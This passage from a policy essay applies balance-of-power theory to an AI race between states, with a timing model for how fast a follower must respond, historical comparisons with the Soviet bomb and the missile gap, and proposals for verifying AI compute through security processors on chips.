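In *Review* (2012), Herrington summarises how Schweller applies his theory to the 1930s. British leaders put stability at home ahead of security abroad. After the Depression, voters wanted social spending and resisted rearmament. Once leaders agreed that Germany was dangerous, they split over whether to keep appeasing Hitler or to follow Churchill and ally with France and the Soviet Union. France was worse off because class and ideological conflict divided the country and its governments fell constantly. Some French politicians thought Hitler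 was bluffing, some thought only the threat of war would stop him, and others would have let him have eastern Europe in return for peace in the west. French policy became a mixture of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement.

Schweller also compares France in two periods. From 1877 to 1898 republicans hesitated to spend more on the army because they feared it would strengthen royalists and the Church. Once those groups had lost influence and the economy was growing, France armed more effectively against Germany. The comparison is useful because the country and the rival stay the same. But France's alliance with Russia weakens it, because France made that alliance in the early 1890s, when domestic divisions were supposedly keeping it from balancing.

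In a review of *Unanswered Threats*, Stangler (2012) objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. The definition requires an aggressor that could not be appeased, and in 1938 people disagreed about whether Germany could be. A government that declined to arm against a state that later proved harmless would not count as underbalancing.

The two accounts, mistaken views of warfare and domestic division, work best for different countries. Stalin passed the buck even though he had no rival factions and no voters to face, so a mistaken view of warfare explains his choice better than domestic division does. Division explains more about France, where leaders disagreed about Hitler as well as about tanks and forts. Both mattered in Britain, where the belief that France could hold out made it easier to put social spending first.

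### What the argument implies for AI

Christensen and Snyder wrote about European armies, so applying their argument to AI is an inference. They did apply it to one newer technology, suggesting that leaders who trusted missile defences might support their allies more boldly, as Chamberlain did once he trusted his fighter aircraft. They also warned that the theory works less well where sea and air power matter more than land borders, and that nuclear weapons may make each great power too hard to conquer for the pre-war pattern to return. The argument is still relevant to a world with only two leading AI powers because the United States depends on foreign suppliers for its chips.

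A belief that the first mover in AI wins would have much the same effect as the belief in 1914 that attackers had the advantage. If American leaders thought that a lead of a few months could become permanent, they would think they had no time to replace a lost supplier. They would then have strong reasons to support the countries that provide their computing power, whatever those countries did.

- **Taiwan** would matter most. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. A war there would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because they buy far more of those chips.
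- **South Korea** comes next. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and it has a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour. Micron, an American company, makes this memory too but could not quickly replace both.
- **The Netherlands** has the only company, ASML, that makes the machines used to print the finest circuits. Nobody is threatening to invade it, so Washington would worry more that the Dutch might stop cooperating with its export controls. Losing new machines would also take longer to hurt than losing chips, since factories could go on using those they have. In a race that leaders expected to last a year or two, the Netherlands would be less urgent than the other two.

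One difference from 1914 makes the United States less bound to Taiwan than Germany was to Austria-Hungary. Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army in order to fight, but a war over Taiwan would probably stop chip production there even if the United States won. Taiwan's factories therefore give the United States a reason to deter a war, but not to keep fighting one after they are destroyed. The United States can also depend less on Taiwan by building factories at home, and TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. This gives Taiwan a reason to keep its best production on the island.

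If leaders think instead that followers can catch up cheaply, the theory predicts buck-passing. A middle power that expects to download a nearly equal model within months has little reason to pay for a counterweight to the American lead. It could leave that cost to China, whose companies spend heavily on open-weight models. Within Europe, smaller countries could leave the cost to France and Germany. Governments worried about China could leave the United States to pay for staying ahead of it. Each might buy only enough computing power for its own hospitals and ministries, a modern version of limited liability. The plan would fail if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models or if catching up became much more expensive. A country that had waited could not then build data centres and train engineers in a few months.

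As in the 1930s, some of these beliefs would be convenient. A government that cannot persuade voters to pay for data centres would like to believe that catching up is cheap. AI companies seeking public money and light regulation benefit from the opposite belief, much as general staffs before 1914 benefited from the belief that the attacker would win.

Governments may also disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage. Christensen and Snyder point out that faith in defence is not necessarily dangerous. In the 1880s every great power looked hard to conquer, which helped dissuade Germany from attacking any of them. This faith became dangerous in the late 1930s because Hitler had less of it than his opponents did. The corresponding danger in AI is that a leading state expects the first mover to win and hurries to use its advantage, while the states that could have balanced against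 it are still waiting to copy its technology cheaply.

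## How much time does a state need to balance against a fast AI lead?

A government that waits to copy the leader's technology assumes it will still have time to respond if copying fails. It will have time only if it can respond before the leader's advantage becomes too great to resist. Nobody knows how long either would take with AI, but a short calculation shows which facts matter most.

### A timing model

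Suppose a single number could express how much power a state gets from AI. The leader's number is R times the follower's, and that ratio grows by a factor of g each year. At some higher ratio, D, the leader could coerce or defeat the follower. The time left, in years, is

log(D ÷ R) ÷ log(g)

To balance against a fast AI lead, a state that has fallen behind has to notice the shift, agree on what to do and build whatever will restore the balance. It succeeds if those steps take less time than it has left.

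Suppose the leader is ahead by 2 to 1, the danger point is 8 to 1 and the ratio doubles every year. The ratio will reach the danger point in two years. A government that takes six months to notice, six to agree and 24 to build needs three years, so its response comes a year too late. If the ratio instead grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, it takes about four years to reach 8 to 1, and the same response is ready about a year early.

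| Yearly growth of the ratio | Time until it reaches 8 to 1 | Ratio when a three-year response arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 7.6 years | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1.4 times | 4.1 years | 5.5 to 1 |
| 1.6 times | 2.9 years | 8.2 to 1 |
| 2 times | 2.0 years | 16 to 1 |
| 3 times | 1.3 years | 54 to 1 |

A follower can also try to raise the danger point, for example by defending its networks better. If it could hold out until the ratio reached 16 to 1, it would gain two years if the ratio grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, but only one year if the ratio doubles each year.

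The calculation leaves out a good deal. It treats AI power as one number, but a state may be far behind in hacking and nearly level in drones. Nobody knows where the danger point lies, and states with nuclear weapons may never reach it. Noticing a lead could take much longer than six months, because private companies hold the best evidence of it. On the other hand, the steps can overlap, since a government can order power lines before it settles the rest of its policy.

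A response can also arrive in time but be too small. A follower that is behind by 5.5 to 1 must nearly triple its capability, on top of its normal growth, to get back to 2 to 1.

The leader may react as well. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build AI that could replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each is more likely to sacrifice safety for speed when the benefits of being first seem larger than the risks. A follower's build-up could therefore make the leader speed up, which would raise g. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds the possibility of a preemptive strike and finds that it makes the race less stable.

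### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Analysts usually express an AI lead in months. The ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's also depends on how fast capability is growing. If it grows fourfold a year, a leader six months ahead has twice the follower's capability. If it grows sixteenfold a year, the same leader has four times the follower's capability. A constant lag means a constant ratio only while the growth rate is constant. If growth speeds up, a follower that stays six months behind is losing ground.

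These growth rates are plausible. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. A forum post on this work, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would mean a ratio of roughly 3 to 1 in task length. But the measure covers only coding, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts, and a threefold lead in task length does not translate into a threefold lead in military strength.

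The most recent estimate of the lag comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) finds, for each major open-weight model, the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, but the count rises every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag shows no obvious trend over the longer run, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

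Other methods give longer lags. On its own capability index, the research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch average. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. An older comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would perform in a government's ministries, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions that are already on the internet.

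All of these figures compare open-weight models with the best publicly released proprietary models, so they show roughly what any state could download. They exclude any models that Chinese companies may be withholding, and Raschka notes that proprietary labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Being six months behind also matters less for some purposes than for others. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came top in Barry's comparison, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A follower could do real damage with such a model, which may deter a leader even when the ratio between them is large.

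### The gap in compute

In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year but that the United States would keep a large advantage in compute. The first forecast was somewhat too early, and the second has held up. Since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. That is close to the danger point of 8 to 1 in the worked example, but China plainly isn't close to a real danger point. The 8 to 1 figure was arbitrary, and compute is only one ingredient of power.

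One of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is estimated to have about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

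China is constrained more by chips than by electricity, which it has in plenty. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia and will probably not catch up by 2030. China's shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need should ease. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, the compute Nvidia gets from each unit of memory is projected to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, which would cancel a good part of Huawei's gain.

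If Chinese buyers had only Huawei's chips, production at these rates would push the ratio of installed compute above today's 7 to 1. But China also has other chip designers and some imports, and Nvidia sells to many countries, so the increase would be smaller than the production figures suggest. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the leader's capacity grows at that rate, a follower's has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to hold the ratio's growth to 1.4-fold a year. If the follower's capacity grows only 1.65-fold a year, the ratio doubles every year.

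### How long building takes

The 24 months allowed for building in the example would suit a state that can buy chips and already has spare electricity. Elon Musk's xAI got its first large computer in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building. A new data centre usually takes two to three years. Power can take longer, because a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years, as the International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025). Some American developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site, though turbines also have long waiting lists.

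Chip plants take even longer to build. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it was the most experienced chipmaker in the world and could buy every machine it needed. A country that also has to develop the machines, as China does for the most advanced chips, will probably need many more years.

Imports could therefore save a follower more time than almost anything it does at home. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, written in support of keeping the American export controls, estimated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Export controls affect the building step of the timing model, where they can delay a rival's response by two or three years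 but do not prevent it.

### Arms or allies?

If building is so slow, external balancing ought to be attractive. James Morrow, in *Arms versus Allies* (1993), argues that alliances add to a state's security faster than arms do, because the ally's forces already exist. They are also less reliable than arms under the government's own control, since the ally decides for itself whether to fight. Both have domestic drawbacks. Arms require taxes and soldiers, while allies want concessions on matters where the two states' interests differ.

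Britain's experience in the 1930s illustrates the trade-off between building weapons, which takes years, and forming alliances, which is faster but can be less reliable. Britain ordered its first Spitfire fighters in June 1936, and the first squadron received them in August 1938. In 1939, it guaranteed Poland's independence about two weeks after Germany occupied Prague. When Germany invaded Poland that September, Britain declared war but sent no troops to help, and Poland fell in five weeks. Britain was able to use its Spitfires when Germany attacked it in 1940.

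In the timing model, an ally as strong as the follower would immediately halve the ratio. That would give the follower another year if the ratio doubles annually, and about two if it grows 1.4 times a year. But an alliance helps immediately only if the ally already has AI compute to contribute, and most countries have little. According to figures from Bogaart and colleagues, all countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18 percent of the total AI compute since 2022. The United States would lead all of them combined by 4 to 1. If China joined them, the ratio would fall to about 2.6 to 1. No such coalition is in prospect, since it would have to include Japan and Britain, and American companies own many of the data centres in those countries anyway.

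Allies also take time to agree. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of very large shared AI data centres, called gigafactories. A year later it had still not chosen the sites. Middle powers that pool their money may get a better data centre than any could afford alone, but they still need time to build it, and negotiations add months before construction starts.

A coalition of suppliers could act fastest. If the Netherlands and Taiwan withheld machines and chips, they could slow the leader's growth without first catching up. Both would suffer heavily, Taiwan above all, because it relies on the United States for protection against China.

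### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a sudden technological lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union ended it in four years by internal balancing, although it had just lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War.

Stalin needed almost no time to notice the American lead or to decide to match it. Soviet spies had reported on British and American work since 1941, and a small Soviet project was under way by 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he put a committee under his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of an all-out effort. Nearly all of the next four years went into finding uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium. Soviet physicists started an experimental reactor in December 1946 and a production reactor in June 1948, and they tested a bomb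 on 29 August 1949. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to Moscow. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved a year or two, though it couldn't supply the uranium or the factories.

American predictions of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, told the secretary of war in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, thought it might take the Soviet Union as long as twenty years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) named mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, while other officials were still analysing radioactive dust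 from the explosion.

The Soviet response was quick, but the American lead also took a long time to become dangerous. The United States had about 13 bombs in 1947 and about 170 in 1949, and even the 1949 lead of more than a hundred to one was short of the danger point. In May 1949 a military committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

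The Soviet case is encouraging, up to a point, for states that are behind in AI. Soviet agents spent years collecting drawings, whereas an AI follower can download a model almost as good as the best in an afternoon. But Stalin could use prison labour and give the project whatever resources its leaders requested, which few governments could do today. Reactors also produced plutonium at a steady rate, and the plutonium didn't help build more reactors. AI systems can help develop their successors, so a leader's advantage might grow faster, and its rivals might not have the four years that the Soviet Union had.

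### How quickly a technical lead becomes power

New technology has usually taken a long time to make countries richer or stronger. Power stations were selling electricity in American cities in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that factories got most of the productivity gain only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and methods around electric motors. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, but Germany was the first to conquer a country with them. Major American weapons programmes now take more than ten years on average to deliver anything a unit can use. An AI model might design a better missile in a week, but someone still has to test it, build the production line and train the crews.

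Hacking avoids most of these delays, so a follower could have very little time in cyber operations and much more in a land war.

The best evidence that the leader's technical gains are speeding up concerns a single company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training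 without people.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. If that reason is sound, the redacted material is part of the lead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A follower that needed three years to respond would then be too late. But one year of faster progress doesn't show that each speed-up will produce the next. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and the supply of new chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9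 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A single doubling of the pace of AI progress would matter to other states even if it did not compound. If capability had been growing fourfold a year, it would now grow sixteenfold, and a follower that stayed six months behind would drop from half the leader's capability to a quarter. The ratio would then hold steady unless the lag lengthened or the pace rose again. If the follower's research sped up as much as the leader's, its lag would shrink to three months.

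The average lag in Epoch's data went from three months to four, and the gap on its index went from about 7 points to 8. On that evidence, the ratio between the best proprietary and open-weight models is growing slowly, and a state with enough chips could still respond in time if it took three years. But the averages cover only models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when one counts its unreleased models.

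## Can a state see a rival's AI lead in time to respond?

In the timing model, a government had six months to notice that a rival was pulling ahead. Whether that is enough depends on whether the rival is gaining computing power or more capable AI models. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how much computing power a country owns, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. They have much poorer evidence of what the country's best AI models can do, because a model is a set of files that its developer can keep secret.

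### What outsiders can measure

Data centres are the easiest to find because they show up in satellite images, but estimates of the computing power inside are rough. When Cottier and Bye counted cooling units at Huawei's Horinger site, their plausible range ran from less than half to about 1.7 times their best estimate.

Records of electricity use, where an analyst can get them, show how heavily a site is being used. They don't show which chips are inside, which matters because in 2025 Huawei's largest AI system needed more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. They also don't show whether the site is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

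Analysts work out how many chips are sold by dividing the revenue that Nvidia and its suppliers report by estimated prices. The totals are fairly reliable, but it is harder to tell where the chips end up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A country can also use chips that are located in another. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes this point in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), citing a newspaper report that Chinese AI companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls.

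Anyone can test a released model, so released models give the most direct evidence of capability. The result still depends on the test, and open-weight models look further behind the leading models on private tests than on public ones. Training compute is harder to estimate because most leading companies no longer publish the figure. Epoch AI believes its best estimates are within a factor of three of the true figure, and its most speculative ones within a factor of thirty.

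### What stays inside the companies

A state that knew exactly what hardware a rival had could still miss what Brundage calls algorithmic insights, the methods that let a developer get more from each chip. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer with a year's worth of unpublished improvements would get as much from its chips as a rival with nearly three times as many (about 1.8 to 5.3 times as many across the plausible range). Outsiders would not see this advantage, which is at least as large as the error in the Horinger estimate.

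Outsiders also know little about how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. METR could estimate this for Anthropic only because Anthropic let METR's staff in.

Companies also have models that they have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. "Far more powerful" is vague, and employees who want their companies to slow down have a reason to stress the danger. But outsiders can inspect some of the models' output. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had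 tried to prove for more than 150 years.

According to Mills, people at the two companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, the measured gap between released American models and Chinese open-weight ones could shrink while the real gap grew.

States have traditionally used spies to see what rivals are hiding. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. On 8 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, said foreign spies were "actively targeting" the technology and staff of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). China may therefore know more about unreleased American models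 than Japan or Germany does, since an ally has more to lose if Washington catches it spying.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

One recent case shows roughly who learned of a hidden capability, and when. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

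The American government heard first, through private talks with AI companies that began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing down technology.

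Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, learned of the encryption discovery through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed this to journalists on 3 December, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He called the discovery new and valid but would not say which algorithms it affected.

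The public had found out the day before, but the announcements were confusing. Three American agencies said jointly that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On the same day, the NSA separately described a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). It also urged operators of the most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, and at first outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA meant that attack.

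If the talks did begin in the summer, three to six months passed before the first public warning. A government that had not been told would have used up at least half of the six months the timing model allows for noticing, and perhaps all of them. This was a favourable case, because the companies wanted defenders to know. A state that meant to exploit such a weakness would keep it secret for longer. Britain hid its success against the German Enigma cipher machine until the 1970s, and Germany kept using the machine until its surrender in 1945.

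### How much is a warning sign worth?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance its rival has made a secret breakthrough in codebreaking. It then learns that the rival has ordered its own agencies to replace their encryption in a hurry. Assume such an order follows 80 percent of real breakthroughs but also appears in 20 percent of cases without one, since governments hurry for other reasons.

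Out of 100 such situations, 10 involve a real breakthrough, and the sign appears in 8 of those. It also appears in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 situations with the sign therefore involve a breakthrough, so when a government sees the sign, the chance of a breakthrough is about 31 percent. The sign is probably a false alarm, even though it is four times as likely to appear with a breakthrough as without one.

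A false alarm can nevertheless be worth acting on. Let p be the chance that the breakthrough is real, M the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and F the cost of acting if it is not. The government should act when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

At 31 percent, it should act if M is more than 2.25 times F.

| Evidence | Chance of a breakthrough | Act if M is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Government looked and found no sign | 2.7% | 36 times F |
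| Government has not looked | 10% | 9 times F |
| One sign | 31% | 2.25 times F |
| Two independent signs | 64% | 0.56 times F |
| Three independent signs | 88% | 0.14 times F |

The last two rows apply only if the signs are independent. Constantin's article summarises VandeHei's, so a foreign ministry that treated them as separate reports would count the same evidence twice. A rival can also weaken the evidence by hiding its work better. If the sign appeared in only 30 percent of real cases, seeing it would raise the chance only from 10 percent to 14 percent, and not seeing it would lower the chance to 9 percent.

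Whether a state should act also depends on what it would do. States will have to replace their old encryption anyway because of quantum computers, so they would lose little by acting on a false alarm. A government should probably start even if it sees only a 10 percent chance that a rival is ahead, without waiting for a sign. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber centre, which knew of the discovery, kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, although Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. A crash programme of data centres would cost far more, but the state could still use them if the alarm proved false.

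A preventive attack on the rival's laboratories could start a needless war. If F were ten times M, the government should be more than 91 percent sure before attacking, which in this example would take four independent signs. Each month spent collecting them leaves less time to respond.

The 10 percent starting estimate is a guess. After one sign, a government that started at 2 percent would reach about 8 percent, and one that started at 30 percent would reach 63 percent, so two ministries could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

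### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets could have several hundred intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

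American spy planes had found no such force, but they had photographed only part of the country. Photographs from the first spy satellites largely settled the question. In September 1961 the American estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead and went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

American intelligence had made the opposite mistake over the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. Poor information can lead a government to miss a real advance or to imagine one. People with something to gain may also skew the estimates. The air force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, warns in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that AI companies have strong incentives to oversell what their technology will do for military power in order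 to attract investment.

Satellites could correct the mistake because a Soviet missile of that type needed a large launch pad and a railway line. Satellites can count AI data centres in much the same way, but they cannot see a secret algorithm.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many subjects. When states can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, they assume the worst and build up their own. They may also decide that striking soon is safer than falling behind. Kreps sees this pattern from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster progress could be safer, as long as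 other governments can follow it through published tests and evidence of how much compute each developer uses. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to an action such as a blockade.

Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners. They used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. Governments would be under similar pressure. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out how to live with each other's weapons, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel it had to attack first, even with incomplete information.

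Mueller thinks the pace of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. An AI weapon that could disarm a rival may be impossible, but a government that expects its rival to have one soon may still act on that belief. He is still the most hopeful of the three, because he thinks leaders rarely take large risks knowingly, deterrence usually succeeds, and China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them.

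Kreps's argument requires progress to be open as well as fast. By late 2026 progress was fast but largely closed at the frontier. VandeHei writes that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival does not. It is also doubtful that fast progress would end the uncertain period. She notes that people mean different things by AGI, so there may be no moment at which every government knows where it stands.

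The Cuban missile crisis is a difficult case for her because better information did not calm the side that was behind. The crisis came in October 1962, a year after satellites had cleared up most of the uncertainty about Soviet missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because the United States was far ahead and now knew it.

The warning-sign calculation partly supports Brundage, because faster progress leaves a government less time to collect a second or third sign. It must act on weaker evidence or risk acting too late. His forecasts have also held up better than Kreps's assumption that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. He expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than a year later. Speed cannot be the whole problem, though, because the missile gap was dangerous even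 though the Soviet programme was moving slowly.

Mueller's argument explains the missile gap best, since American leaders reacted to missiles that did not exist. But beliefs do respond to evidence, as they did in 1961, so what governments can see still matters. The caution he describes may also lead a government to do nothing when the signs are ambiguous, and the likely result is then underbalancing rather than war.

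Openness probably helps most when it comes early. A follower that learns it is behind with three or four years left can still build data centres or look for allies. If it learns only when the race is nearly lost, it may become desperate. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that went to war out of desperation.

### Making capability visible through chips

Nuclear weapons treaties worked partly because inspectors could count missiles and find enrichment plants. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need extensive access to tell them apart, and that access would reveal commercial and military secrets.

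Chip-based verification is meant to let governments check a rival's AI development while limiting what the rival has to reveal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small security processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could let another government check claims about what the chip had done or would do. For instance, it might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model.

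Rival governments would first have to trust the device. They could design it together and make each other justify every choice, because a hidden flaw might let one side cheat. People have long suspected the NSA, for example, of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Alternatively, each side could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

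The makers could cheat too, so inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they sampled one device in a thousand and could always recognise a compromised one, their chance of detecting a batch of compromised devices would be less than 10 percent for a batch of 100, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret programme large enough to train a frontier model but badly against theft, since Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a model out of the system.

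Existing chips have no such device. If worldwide capacity kept growing about 3.3-fold a year and every new AI chip carried the device from some date onward, older chips would make up about 30 percent of that capacity after one year and 9 percent after two. The older chips could still train and run powerful models, so an international body would have to register them, along with chip factories and large data centres, and rely on intelligence agencies to look for any that are secret. China's efforts to make its own chips would complicate this, because inspectors would have to watch two supply chains.

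The leader would also have to agree to all of it. The United States might agree if it feared a secret Chinese programme more than it valued its own secrecy, but the cryptography findings suggest it values secrecy a good deal.

Even a perfect system would report only how chips were used, not how good a developer's algorithms were or what its researchers had learned from their models. In the summer of 2026, an inspector might have confirmed exactly how long an unreleased model had run, and on how many chips, without learning that it had helped uncover a weakness in the world's encryption.

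## Can nuclear weapons or sabotage replace balancing that comes too late?

A state that cannot build up its AI or find useful allies in time still has two ways to avoid domination. If it has nuclear weapons, it can count on them to deter an attack however far behind it falls. It can also sabotage the leader's AI projects, or threaten to. In the timing model, nuclear weapons would raise the ratio at which the leader becomes dangerous, and sabotage would lower the ratio the leader has reached.

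### Why a weak nuclear state is dangerous to invade

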